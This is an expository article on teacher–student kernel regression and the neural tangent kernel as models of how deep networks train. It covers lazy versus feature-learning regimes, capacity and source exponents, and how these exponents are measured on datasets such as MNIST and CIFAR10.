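# Teacher–Student Kernel Regression as a Model of How Deep Networks Train

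## What the teacher–student kernel model is

Teacher–student kernel regression is a mathematical model of learning from examples. One function, the teacher, labels a stream of inputs, usually with random noise added. A second function, the student, starts at zero, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to match its outputs to the labels. The student is simple enough that a formula gives its loss, the measure of how far its outputs are from the labels, throughout training. Realistic deep neural networks have no such formula, so researchers often study the student instead to understand how deep networks train.

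Anyone who trains a deep network knows the update rule exactly and can record every weight and gradient, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Training is still hard to analyze mathematically because the weights interact. A network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next and passes the results through nonlinear functions, so the effect of changing one weight depends on the current values of all the others. Simon and colleagues compare kernel regression to the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve exactly to build intuition about atoms they cannot solve. The comparison is a little generous, since hydrogen is an atom, while a deep network behaves like kernel regression only under some conditions.

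The attempt looks worthwhile because large networks and kernel regression both produce power laws. For large networks, these are the neural scaling laws, the empirical finding that final loss falls as a power law in model size, amount of data and training compute. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, give the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022: L(M, D) = L₀ + C_M M^(−α_M) + C_D D^(−α_D), where M is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data and L₀ is the loss that remains however large M and D become. The exponents vary from task to task. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, quote measured data exponents of about 0.3 for speech recognition and 0.06 to 0.09 for language modelling. Ten times the data halves the error at an exponent of 0.3, but reduces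 it by only 13 to 19 percent at 0.06 to 0.09. Simon and colleagues report that no theory can yet reliably predict these exponents from the data and the architecture. In kernel regression, a theorist can see where the exponents come from.

### The teacher and the student

Regression means predicting a number y from an input x, given examples of such pairs. The most familiar version fits a straight line. A feature map φ gives it more reach by turning each input into a list of numbers, φ(x) = (φ₁(x), φ₂(x), …), called features. The features can be any fixed functions of x (squares, cosines, the inner activations of some frozen network), and there may be infinitely many of them. The teacher takes a weighted sum of the features and adds noise:

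y = ⟨φ(x), θ*⟩ + ε

The angle brackets denote an inner product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. The list θ* holds the teacher's weights, which never change. The label noise ε is a random number with mean zero and variance σ², independent of x. The student has the same form with its own weights v, all zero at the start:

f(x) = ⟨φ(x), v⟩

This student is linear in its weights but can be nonlinear in x, depending on its features. Simon and colleagues compare it with another solvable model, the deep linear network, which is linear in the input and nonlinear in the weights. In Li and colleagues' general version, the student has only M weights and so cannot represent everything the teacher does, which is how the theory accounts for model size. When M is large enough, the student and teacher share all their features, and this is the easiest case to start with.

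The loss on a single example is half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)². The population risk is the expected loss on an example not used in training. Even a perfect student, with v = θ*, has a population risk of σ²/2, because the noise cannot be predicted from x. The excess risk is the population risk minus σ²/2.

The excess risk has a short formula if the features are uncorrelated with one another. Li and colleagues assume that they are, and the assumption costs nothing, because rotating the features into uncorrelated ones leaves the course of training unchanged. Write λ_j for the average of φ_j(x)² over inputs. The student's error before noise is Σ_j φ_j(x)(v_j − θ*_j). Square it and take the average, and every cross term vanishes, leaving

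excess risk = ½ Σ_j λ_j (v_j − θ*_j)²

Each feature contributes its own term, and no term involves another feature's weight. That separation is what a deep network lacks.

### Two features

Take an input with two independent coordinates, x = (x₁, x₂), both normally distributed with mean zero, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 0.01. Let the features be the coordinates themselves, so that λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.01, and let both of the teacher's weights equal 1. Without noise, the label is simply x₁ + x₂. The student starts from v = (0, 0), and its excess risk is

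½ (1 × 1² + 0.01 × 1²) = 0.505

Both weights are off by 1, but the first contributes 0.5 to the risk and the second contributes 0.005. A student that learned the first weight exactly and left the second unchanged would remove 99 percent of its excess risk. Label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would keep the population risk from falling below 0.005, the same amount the second feature contributes.

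### The same model as a kernel

Gradient descent trains the student by moving its weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest; the learning rate η sets the size of the step. For a single example (x, y) the update is

v ← v − η (f(x) − y) φ(x)

Now ask what this does to the student's prediction at some other input x'. The prediction there is ⟨φ(x'), v⟩, so it changes by −η (f(x) − y) ⟨φ(x), φ(x')⟩. The features have dropped out except for one number, the inner product of the two feature lists. That number, as a function of the two inputs, is the kernel:

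K(x, x') = ⟨φ(x), φ(x')⟩

A kernel measures similarity. An error at x changes the prediction at x' a lot if K(x, x') is large and not at all if K(x, x') is zero. In the two-feature case, suppose the first training example is x = (1, 0.1) with label 1.1, and η = 0.1. The weights go from zero to (0.11, 0.011), and the prediction at x' = (1, −0.1) becomes 0.1089. We can get the same prediction from the kernel without computing the weights, since K(x, x') = 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and 0.1 × 1.1 × 0.99 = 0.1089. Every later step works the same way, so linear regression on the features and regression with the kernel K make the same predictions throughout training.

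The kernel form is most useful when there are too many features to list. Spigler and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls with the squared distance between two inputs. This kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, but a computer can evaluate it in one line of code. The student's prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. The kernel also connects the model to deep learning, because if the features are the gradients of a network's output with respect to its parameters, K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

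The numbers λ_j are also the eigenvalues of the kernel K. A function e is an eigenfunction of K if multiplying e(x) by K(x', x) and averaging over all inputs x gives λ e(x'), the same function scaled by a number λ called its eigenvalue. In the example, averaging K(x', x) x₂ gives 0.01 x'₂, so x₂ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.01. In general, the eigenfunctions are the uncorrelated features rescaled to unit size, e_j = φ_j/√λ_j, and K(x, x') = Σ_j λ_j e_j(x) e_j(x'). An eigenfunction together with its eigenvalue is called a mode.

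Rescaling changes the target's coefficients but not the target itself. In the example, the teacher's weights are 1 and 1, and the same function written in unit-size eigenfunctions is 1·e₁ + 0.1·e₂. Li and colleagues state their assumptions in terms of the weights, whereas Spigler and colleagues use the eigenfunction coefficients, which can confuse a reader comparing the papers. In the cases of most interest, the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients both fall off as powers of j, so two exponents describe the whole problem.

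### Fresh data and reused data

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. One-pass SGD draws a new batch every time and never returns to an old one. Li and colleagues write its step as

v_{k+1} = v_k − η_k (∇R(v_k) + ξ_k)

Here R is the population risk and ξ_k is the gradient noise, the difference between the batch gradient and the true gradient. The noise has mean zero.

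The average is zero because the weights v_k depend only on earlier batches, so the new batch is independent of them. For the same reason, the new batch's average loss, computed before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the population risk, and the training curve of one-pass SGD matches the test curve apart from sampling error. This error can be large for small batches. At the start of the noiseless two-feature example, the loss on a single input has a mean of 0.505, equal to the population risk, and a standard deviation of about 0.71. Averaging over a batch of 100 reduces the standard deviation to 0.07.

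The argument fails when data is reused, because the weights then depend on the examples used to measure the loss. Suppose the student sees only the example x = (1, 0.1) with label 1.1, repeatedly. Every update points along (1, 0.1), so the weights settle at about (1.089, 0.109), where the training loss is zero. The excess risk there is about 0.008, and more training won't reduce it because a single example cannot determine both weights.

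### Where the model comes from

The teacher–student setup comes from the statistical physics of the late 1980s. Physicists had by then developed methods for spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the interactions between atoms are random but fixed. According to *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013), Elizabeth Gardner took the key step by applying these methods to the weights of a neural network, with the training examples playing the role of the random interactions.

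A perceptron is a single unit that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. In one problem, every input gets a random label, and the task is to find whether any setting of the weights can reproduce all the labels. This is a question about memory, because there is no rule to discover. In a second problem, another perceptron with hidden weights supplies the labels, so there is a rule to learn and a right answer to compare with. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, trace the teacher–student setting to this second problem. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) uses the same setting, with a perceptron that has to infer the rule of a "reference perceptron" from noisy examples.

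Zdeborová and Krzakala also show that ordinary curve fitting has this form. The teacher sets a value for the acceleration due to gravity, computes the heights of a falling object at known times and adds Gaussian measurement error. The student has to recover the acceleration from these heights. Someone fitting real measurements has to guess how the errors behave, but here the theorist has fixed the noise and the true value in advance and can calculate exactly how well any method does. The conclusions are established only for the kind of data the teacher generates. Some of this work also lets the teacher and student differ. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) treats rules that the student's architecture cannot reproduce, as is the case for any student with fewer features than its teacher.

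Most early results described the network after training had finished. In 1990 Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, tracked the error during training. They made the student linear by having it output a weighted sum without the perceptron's sign function, and trained it by gradient descent on a fixed set of examples from a linear teacher. The error is then a sum of decaying exponentials, one for each eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of the training inputs, and each eigenvalue sets how fast its term decays. The kernel model has the same structure. However, Krogh and Hertz used random binary inputs with no favoured direction, so their model lacked the long tail of ever smaller eigenvalues that theorists now use to explain scaling laws.

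Spigler and colleagues took up the teacher–student framework in 2019, after other researchers had already applied it to kernels. Their teacher is a random function whose smoothness is determined by one kernel, and their student does regression with a second kernel that need not match the first. (Geostatisticians had long done much the same thing under the name of kriging.) To see what a theory had to explain, they first ran kernel regression on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs), with each divided into two classes. The test error fell with the number of training examples n roughly as n^(−0.4) on MNIST and n^(−0.1) on CIFAR10, and the choice between two kernels made no real difference. Existing guarantees did not match these exponents. If the target is merely continuous with bounded slope, the guaranteed exponent is 1 over the number of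 input dimensions, which is 1/784 for MNIST. If the target is as smooth as the kernel's own function space requires, the exponent should be about 1/2. The measured values lie in between, so a useful theory needs an adjustable measure of how well a target suits a kernel.

Recent work uses the same basic setup to describe more of the training curve. Li and colleagues derive the loss at every moment of one-pass SGD, up to constant factors, for learning rates and batch sizes that change during training. In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) give teacher and student identical features and train on a fixed data set with random noise added to the updates. Their calculated test error falls to a minimum and then rises. The teacher–student method is also still used outside regression. In *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with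 Statistical Mechanics* (2026), teacher and student are both neural networks, the teacher generates an entire data set rather than labels, and the similarity between their weights measures what the student has learned.

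## When a deep network behaves like kernel regression

Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region. A network's output is a smooth function of its parameters, apart from kinks if it uses the ReLU activation function, max(x, 0). So if training moves the parameters only a little, the output is nearly linear in their change, and the network behaves like the linear student of kernel regression with a particular set of features. How far training moves the parameters depends mostly on the network's width and on the scale of its weights and outputs.

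### From the network to the kernel

Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with parameters w, and w₀ for the random parameters it starts with. The first-order Taylor expansion around w₀ is

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ⟨∇f(x; w₀), w − w₀⟩

The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) gives the rate at which the output at x changes with each parameter. It depends on x but not on w, so it is a fixed, usually nonlinear, feature map. The displacement w − w₀ corresponds to the student's weights v and, like them, starts at zero. The only difference from the student is the added initial output f(x; w₀), which does not change.

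With these features, the kernel is the NTK:

K(x, x') = ⟨∇f(x; w), ∇f(x'; w)⟩

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced this kernel. To see how it governs training, take the squared loss ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² over a set of training examples and let the parameters follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The parameters then move at the rate dw/dt = −Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) ∇f(x_i; w). By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ⟨∇f(x; w), dw/dt⟩, which is

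df(x)/dt = −Σ_i K_t(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i)

where K_t is the kernel at the parameters of time t. The student's own update in kernel regression has the same form.

This equation is exact and holds for any differentiable network. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, start from its integral over the whole of training, a formula they credit to Pedro Domingos. Although the formula resembles a kernel machine, it can only describe a finished run and cannot predict a new one, because K_t depends on the parameters at time t, which are unknown until the training is run.

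Prediction becomes possible if K_t keeps its starting value K. Collect the training errors f(x_i) − y_i in a list u, and the kernel values between pairs of training inputs in a matrix, also called K. The equation becomes linear:

du/dt = −K u, with solution u(t) = e^(−Kt) u(0)

Along each eigenvector of the matrix, the error decays exponentially at a rate equal to the eigenvalue, much as in Krogh and Hertz's linear perceptron. These eigenvectors are the finite-data versions of the kernel's modes. If the matrix has an inverse, training ends with

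f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀)

where k(x) lists the kernel between x and each training input, and y and f₀ on the right list the labels and the initial outputs on the training inputs. This is kernel regression without regularisation, fitted to whatever the initial network got wrong. The random initial function never quite goes away, except at the training inputs themselves. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, remove it either by subtracting the initial output from the model or by giving every hidden unit a twin with the opposite output weight.

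### What keeps the kernel fixed

A very small network shows what makes the kernel move. Let it have one input, one hidden layer of n units and no nonlinearity:

f(x) = c Σ_i a_i b_i x

All the a_i start at 1, and the b_i start half at +1 and half at −1, so the initial output is zero. The single training example is x = 1 with label y. The derivative of the output with respect to a_i is c b_i, and with respect to b_i it is c a_i, so K = c² Σ_i (a_i² + b_i²), which starts at 2nc². Under gradient flow the quantity K² − 4c²f² stays constant. By the time the output reaches y, the kernel has therefore grown by the factor

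K_end / K_start = √(1 + (y/(nc))²)

The formula holds because the sum of the products a_i b_i must reach y/c for the network to output y. This change is spread across n units, so each product changes by about y/(nc).

Whether the kernel freezes as the network widens depends on the prefactor c, which can be chosen freely. A sum of n random terms has a typical size of √n, so setting c = 1/√n keeps a random initial output moderate in size at any width. With this choice and y = 1, the kernel grows by 12 percent at width 4, 0.5 percent at width 100 and 0.005 percent at width 10,000. With c = 1/n, it grows by 41 percent at every width.

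Jacot and colleagues proved the corresponding result for fully connected networks of any depth. They divide each layer's weighted sum by the square root of the number of units feeding into it, which is equivalent to c = 1/√n, and draw the weights from a standard normal distribution. As the hidden widths go to infinity, one layer after another, the initial kernel converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the scale of the initial weights. In this limit, the kernel also stays constant for any fixed length of training. The proof requires a smooth activation function, though they suspect that this is unnecessary, and their simulations use ReLU. In a network of depth 4, the kernel grew visibly over 200 training steps at width 500 and hardly changed at width 10,000. Narrower networks also converged faster, which the kernel's growth would explain, because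 doubling the kernel has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) is the main source for the size of the error at finite width. Suppose the infinite-width kernel matrix has smallest eigenvalue λ_min > 0 and largest eigenvalue λ_max, and the learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max). Then, throughout training, the gap between the network's output and its linear expansion shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the width n grows, and so does the change in the kernel. In practice the kernel changed less than this bound allows. When Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps, the change fell roughly as 1/n, as it does in the small network above. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) also puts the leading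 correction at order 1/n. Replacing the finite network's own initial kernel with the infinite-width kernel introduces a larger error, of order 1/√n, so predictions are more accurate if they start from the network's own kernel.

More data and more depth both weaken these guarantees. Lee and colleagues found that the gap grows with the size of the data set, so a larger set needs a wider network. Their theorem also does not cover one-pass SGD on a kernel with a power-law spectrum, whose eigenvalues approach zero. The infinite-width limit keeps the number of layers fixed while the width grows. According to *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022), it can therefore model only very wide and shallow networks, and when depth and width are comparable the kernel may be random and may change during training. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019)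 concludes that deep and wide ReLU networks can learn features from the data even in the lazy regime.

Chizat and colleagues showed that the effect is really about scale, and that a model need not be wide, or even a neural network, to have it. They ask whether one gradient step changes the loss by a much larger fraction than it changes the gradient features. For squared loss this happens when

κ = (distance from initial output to labels) × (size of second derivative) / (size of first derivative)²

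is much less than 1. Multiply the model's output by a factor α. The second derivative grows by α and the squared first derivative by α², and the distance to the labels stays about the same if the output starts near zero. So κ falls as 1/α. For the small network, κ = y/(2nc), which gives a kernel growth of √(1 + 4κ²).

Their theorem states that, over a fixed training time, the gap between the scaled model and its linear expansion is at most of order 1/α if the output starts at zero. It does not require a positive smallest eigenvalue, so it also applies to training on the population risk. But the bound grows as the square of the number of steps, so a long run could need a very large α for the bound to guarantee anything.

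### Lazy training and feature learning

Chizat and colleagues call this kind of training lazy because the model fits the data while its parameters hardly move. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) defines training as lazy when the NTK is constant and rich when it is not. Rich training is also called feature learning.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, define both regimes in the limit of infinite width. A way of setting up a network admits feature learning if, for some input and some training run, the activations of the last hidden layer change by an amount that does not vanish in this limit. It is in the kernel regime if every training step updates the output according to one fixed kernel in the same limit. They prove that any set-up whose outputs stay bounded and change during training falls into exactly one of these regimes. This needs proof because the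 first definition concerns hidden activations and the second concerns outputs. The proof assumes particular nonlinear activation functions.

A network's parametrisation fixes how its initial weights and learning rates scale with its width n. The standard parametrisation, the default in PyTorch, has no explicit prefactors and draws smaller initial weights instead. Yang and Hu designed the maximal update parametrisation (μP) so that every layer changes as much as it can without instability. It starts the output weights at about 1/n instead of 1/√n and gives the layers different effective learning rates. The mean-field parametrisation applies to networks with one hidden layer and divides the output by n.

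| Parametrisation | Learning rate | Behaviour as the width n grows |
|---|---|---|
| NTK | constant | lazy |
| Standard | shrinks as 1/n | lazy |
| Standard | constant | unstable, outputs blow up |
| Mean-field | grows as n | feature learning |
| μP | constant | feature learning |

A network of any width undergoes lazy training if its initial output is zero, its output is multiplied by a large factor α, and the learning rate is reduced to match.

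These results hold at infinite width, but real networks are finite. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes the range between these regimes with one number, the richness r, which runs from 0 to ½. The change in a hidden layer's activations at a training step grows as n^r, where n is the width. The second-order term that the Taylor expansion leaves out is about n^(2r−1) times the size of the first-order term. This ratio shrinks as 1/n at r = 0, the NTK parametrisation, and stays constant at r = ½, which is μP. Any r below ½ gives lazy training in the infinite limit, but networks can approach that limit very slowly as width grows. At r = 0.4 and a width of 1,000, the neglected term is still about a quarter of the size of the first-order term, if the constants are near 1. Karkada also found that a standard convolutional network trained stably at moderate widths, while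 the theory predicts trouble only at much larger widths. He suggests that standard networks at practical sizes may behave much like μP networks, so a wide network with default settings is not necessarily lazy.

Fixed features have a large drawback. Yang and Hu point out that in the kernel limit, a pretrained network does no better on a new task than a randomly initialized one, because training doesn't change its features. They tested this on Word2Vec, a method for learning word representations from text. The NTK's representations of American cities and states were essentially random, while networks that learn features separated the two groups more cleanly as they became wider. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) compares the rich and lazy regimes on the task of judging whether two inputs are the same or different. Rich networks formed a general representation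 of sameness, while lazy networks relied on statistical associations that took a large amount of training data to learn and depended heavily on the dimension of the input.

There was an early dispute about which regime practical networks are in. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,024 channels on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and its curves closely followed those of its linear expansion. They suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might be operating in this regime. Chizat and colleagues compared test accuracy on the same data set:

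| Network | Trained normally | Linear expansion |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, widened | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, widened | 91.0% | 56.7% |

Both results can be right. Lee and colleagues deliberately chose wide networks and small learning rates, and their experiment shows that networks set up this way train lazily. Chizat and colleagues asked whether lazy training could explain good performance, and it seems it could not. The size of the gap they found between linear models and normal networks is less certain, because the linear models reached only 55 to 61 percent accuracy on the training images and so failed to fit the data. They also mention a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4 percent, which is still well below the normal networks.

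Later work has mostly accepted the gap and tried to explain or close it. Huang (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, attributes it to changes in the kernel and derives an infinite chain of differential equations that describes them. Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-induced NTK*, look for a better fixed kernel by taking depth rather than width to infinity, but in their experiments it performed about as well as the usual NTK.

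### The theorem and the hypothesis

People who say that deep networks behave like kernel regression may mean either of two things, and the evidence for them is very different.

One is the exact correspondence, in which a network in the lazy regime follows the kernel equation up to an error that shrinks with width or output scale. This is a theorem, and it lets us predict the loss without fitting any parameters, from the eigenvalues of the architecture's NTK and the target's coefficients. In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) derived the average test error of kernel regression for any number of training examples. They used the NTK to apply the formula to wide networks and found close agreement on synthetic data and handwritten digits. Any disagreement would have come from their approximations or from networks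 that were not lazy enough.

The other is the hypothesis that networks which do learn features still have loss curves of the same form as kernel regression. No theorem implies this, and Yang and Hu's result rules out the exact version, since an infinitely wide network that learns features does not follow any fixed kernel. The resemblance could still hold for some purposes and fail for others. For example, kernel regression might correctly describe how the learning rate affects gradient noise but be wrong about how much data a task needs, as the same–different experiment suggests it would be for that task.

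Li and colleagues' work on functional scaling laws uses both the exact correspondence and the looser resemblance. They remark that the features in their model may be the gradients of a neural network, in which case the correspondence is exact and the network's depth and activation function determine the capacity exponent β. When they apply their loss formula to language models, they fit its form to the recorded losses, which assumes only resemblance. They describe kernel regression with power-law eigenvalues as a "widely adopted surrogate for scaling-law analysis", and it can only be a surrogate for a model whose usefulness depends on pretraining.

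Researchers rely on the hypothesis partly because the theorem covers only lazy networks, while the networks that matter most in practice learn features. Developing a theory of feature learning as complete as the theory of kernels is, according to Karkada, arguably the major open problem in the field. The tools for studying kernels already exist. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) credits the NTK with a resurgence of research on kernel regression, and its results remain useful to researchers who treat the model as an analogy.

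Chizat and colleagues note that any model stays close to its linear expansion at the start of training. Their reasoning doesn't require random parameters, so it also applies to a network restarted from any later checkpoint. Over a short enough stretch of training, every smooth network therefore trains like a kernel regression with the kernel it has at that moment. The argument does not establish how long that stretch lasts, which depends on how fast the kernel changes in practice, or why a kernel shaped by training should have the power-law spectrum that the theory assumes.

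The hypothesis therefore has to be tested case by case. A good fit to a single language-model run is weak evidence, because a formula with several adjustable constants can match many smoothly falling curves. Predicting the loss under a learning-rate schedule not used in the fit is a stronger test. An even stronger test would be to measure the exponents directly from a network's kernel and target, then predict the loss without fitting them.

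## The two exponents that describe the kernel and the target

Predicting a network's loss without fitting it requires first measuring the kernel's eigenvalues λ_j and the teacher's weights θ*_j. Theorists usually assume that both follow power laws, in which case it is enough to measure the two exponents.

### The capacity and source conditions

Number the modes from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The capacity condition is

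λ_j ~ j^(−β), with β > 1

where ~ means equal up to a constant factor. Requiring β > 1 keeps the sum of the eigenvalues finite. With β = 2, the hundredth eigenvalue is 1/10,000 of the first. With β = 1.2, it is 1/251.

A smaller β makes the model richer. Since φ_j = √λ_j e_j, the student needs a weight of j^(β/2) to produce one unit of e_j. For the hundredth mode, that weight is 100 when β = 2 and about 16 when β = 1.2. The weights start at zero, and gradient descent moves them in small steps, so a student with a large β uses only its first few modes in practice, however many it has.

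The source condition describes the target:

λ_j |θ*_j|² ~ j^(−(1+sβ)), with s > 0

The left-hand side is the square of the target's coefficient on e_j, and mode j contributes half of it to the excess risk before training. The sum of these squares over all modes beyond the k-th falls as k^(−sβ). Halving this sum requires doubling k when sβ = 1 and multiplying k by 1,024 when sβ = 0.1. Since λ_k falls as k^(−β), the sum is also proportional to λ_k^s, so s measures how quickly the sum falls as the eigenvalues shrink.

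Li and colleagues call the product α = sβ the intrinsic difficulty of a task, because it depends on the target and not on the eigenvalues. They call s the relative difficulty. A richer kernel has a smaller β, so for the same target it has a larger s = α/β, which makes the task relatively easier. For example, if a target has α = 1, a kernel with β = 2 has s = 0.5, and a kernel with the same eigenfunctions but β = 1.25 has s = 0.8. If training learns every mode with an eigenvalue above 0.01, it learns 10 modes with the first kernel and 40 with the second, so the second leaves about a quarter as much of the target unlearned.

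This argument works only if the two kernels have the same eigenfunctions in the same order. Otherwise, changing the kernel also changes the target's coefficients and therefore α.

### Two meanings of "hard"

Papers on this model divide tasks into easy and hard ones, but they draw the line in different places. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, call a task hard if the target lies outside the function space of the network's initial NTK. A kernel's function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS) contains the functions that the student can represent with weights whose squares have a finite sum. Dividing the source condition by λ_j gives

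|θ*_j|² ~ j^(−1 + (1−s)β)

and these squares have a finite sum only if s > 1. A student can still approximate a target with s below 1 as closely as we like, but the sum of its squared weights grows without limit as the approximation improves.

Li and colleagues call a task hard if s < 1 − 1/β, because the best learning-rate schedule changes form at s = 1 − 1/β. At that value the teacher's weights all have about the same size, and below it they grow with j. For β = 2, Li and colleagues' boundary is s = ½ and Bordelon and colleagues' is s = 1, so a task with s = 0.7 is easy by the first definition and hard by the second.

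Random teachers are often exactly on the lower boundary. If the teacher is a random function whose covariance is the student's kernel, its weights are independent random numbers of equal variance, so s = 1 − 1/β. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, note that such a function is never in the kernel's function space. The scaling exponents that Kramp and colleagues derive also correspond to teacher weights of equal size.

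### Translating the symbols

The symbols vary as much as the definitions. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, write α for "data complexity" and β for "target complexity". Favero and colleagues and *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (2024) use a for the eigenvalues and b for the target's coefficients, while Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan's 2020 paper on learning curves swaps the two letters. Spigler and colleagues use α_S and α_T for the exponents at which the Fourier transforms of the student's and teacher's kernels decay with frequency, for inputs of dimension d. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, include a dictionary of notations, although their entry for Spigler and colleagues appears to contain a misprint.

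| Paper | Capacity exponent β | Source exponent s | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | β | s | |
| Cui and colleagues | α | 2r | their α is not sβ |
| Spigler and colleagues | α_S/d | (α_T − d)/α_S | their β is the learning-curve exponent |
| Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020 | b | (a − 1)/b | |
| Bordelon and colleagues, 2024 | α | β | their β is the source exponent |
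| Favero and colleagues | a | (b − 1)/a | their β is the learning-curve exponent |
| Paquette and colleagues | 2α | (2α + 2β − 1)/(2α) | their β is the decay rate of the teacher's weights |
| *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* | a | (b − 1)/a | |
| Kramp and colleagues | 1 + γ | γ/(1 + γ) | their β is an inverse temperature, so a large β means little noise in the updates |

### Measured exponents

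To measure the exponents on real data, researchers compute the kernel between every pair of examples and diagonalise the resulting matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the number of examples, approximate the kernel's eigenvalues. The inner product of the labels with each eigenvector gives the target's coefficient on that mode, up to scale.

Spigler and colleagues summed the squared coefficients beyond rank n for the two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR10 and fitted a power law to the total, which gave sβ = 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR10. Their theory holds that a student trained on n noiseless examples learns roughly the first n modes and misses the rest, so the fitted exponents should match the learning-curve exponents. The observed learning-curve exponents were about 0.4 and 0.1. The CIFAR10 gap is only about 0.03, but that is roughly 40 percent of the predicted value, which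 matters when extrapolating over many orders of magnitude.

In the same theory, the smoothness required of the target depends on the dimension of the data. If MNIST images filled all 784 dimensions of pixel space, an exponent of 0.4 would require a surprisingly smooth target, with about 150 continuous derivatives. Spigler and colleagues instead estimated the dimension from how the distance between an image and its nearest neighbour shrinks as the data set grows. They found about 15 dimensions for MNIST and about 35 for CIFAR10 (out of 3,072), which reduces the required number of derivatives to two or three.

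Cui and colleagues measured both exponents for four combinations of data and kernel. They fitted sums over all modes beyond rank k instead of the individual coefficients, which are noisy. The MNIST task is to tell even digits from odd ones, the Fashion MNIST task is to tell T-shirts from coats, and the superconductivity task is to predict a material's critical temperature from 81 attributes. The last two columns follow from their values of β and s.

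| Data set | Kernel | β | s | sβ | 1 − 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | polynomial, degree 5 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.65 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Fashion MNIST | polynomial, degree 5 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Superconductivity | Gaussian | 2.7 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The two MNIST rows are a small test of the claim that α is a property of the target. The exponents β and s both change between the kernels, β by more than a third, but sβ hardly changes. All four tasks have s well below 1, so their targets lie outside the kernel's function space. By Li and colleagues' definition, however, classifying MNIST digits is easy for the polynomial kernel and hard for the Gaussian one.

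Cui and colleagues used these exponents to predict the slopes of learning curves without fitting the curves, and the predictions agreed well with the curves. The measured exponents are still rough. The sums follow a power law only over a range of modes and then drop sharply, because a matrix built from a finite data set has finitely many eigenvalues. Cui and colleagues chose the range by eye, and the exponents shift slightly with the choice.

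### Predicting the spectrum from raw data

All of these measurements require a large kernel matrix, and they reveal little about why a data set has its exponents. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions from the covariance matrix of the inputs. The method covers kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and their inner product, including the Gaussian and Laplace kernels and the NTKs of wide fully connected networks.

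The calculation first replaces the kernel by a power series in the inner product. On a sphere whose radius is the typical length of an input, any of these kernels equals

K(x, x') = Σ_ℓ (c_ℓ/ℓ!) (x·x')^ℓ

For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the coefficient c_ℓ is proportional to σ^(−2ℓ). Next, find the principal directions of the data and the variance g_i along each, and let z_i be the input's coordinate in direction i, rescaled to unit variance. Each mode corresponds to a choice of powers m₁, m₂, … with sum ℓ. Its eigenvalue is approximately

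λ = c_ℓ × g₁^(m₁) × g₂^(m₂) × …

and its eigenfunction is a product of Hermite polynomials, one in each z_i. The first three Hermite polynomials are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2.

One-dimensional data show where the polynomials come from. The features of a wide Gaussian kernel are nearly 1, x/σ, x²/(√2σ²) and so on, each much smaller than the one before. The eigenfunction with the largest eigenvalue is therefore almost constant, and the next is almost proportional to x. The third comes from x², which overlaps with the constant function, and subtracting that overlap leaves a multiple of z² − 1.

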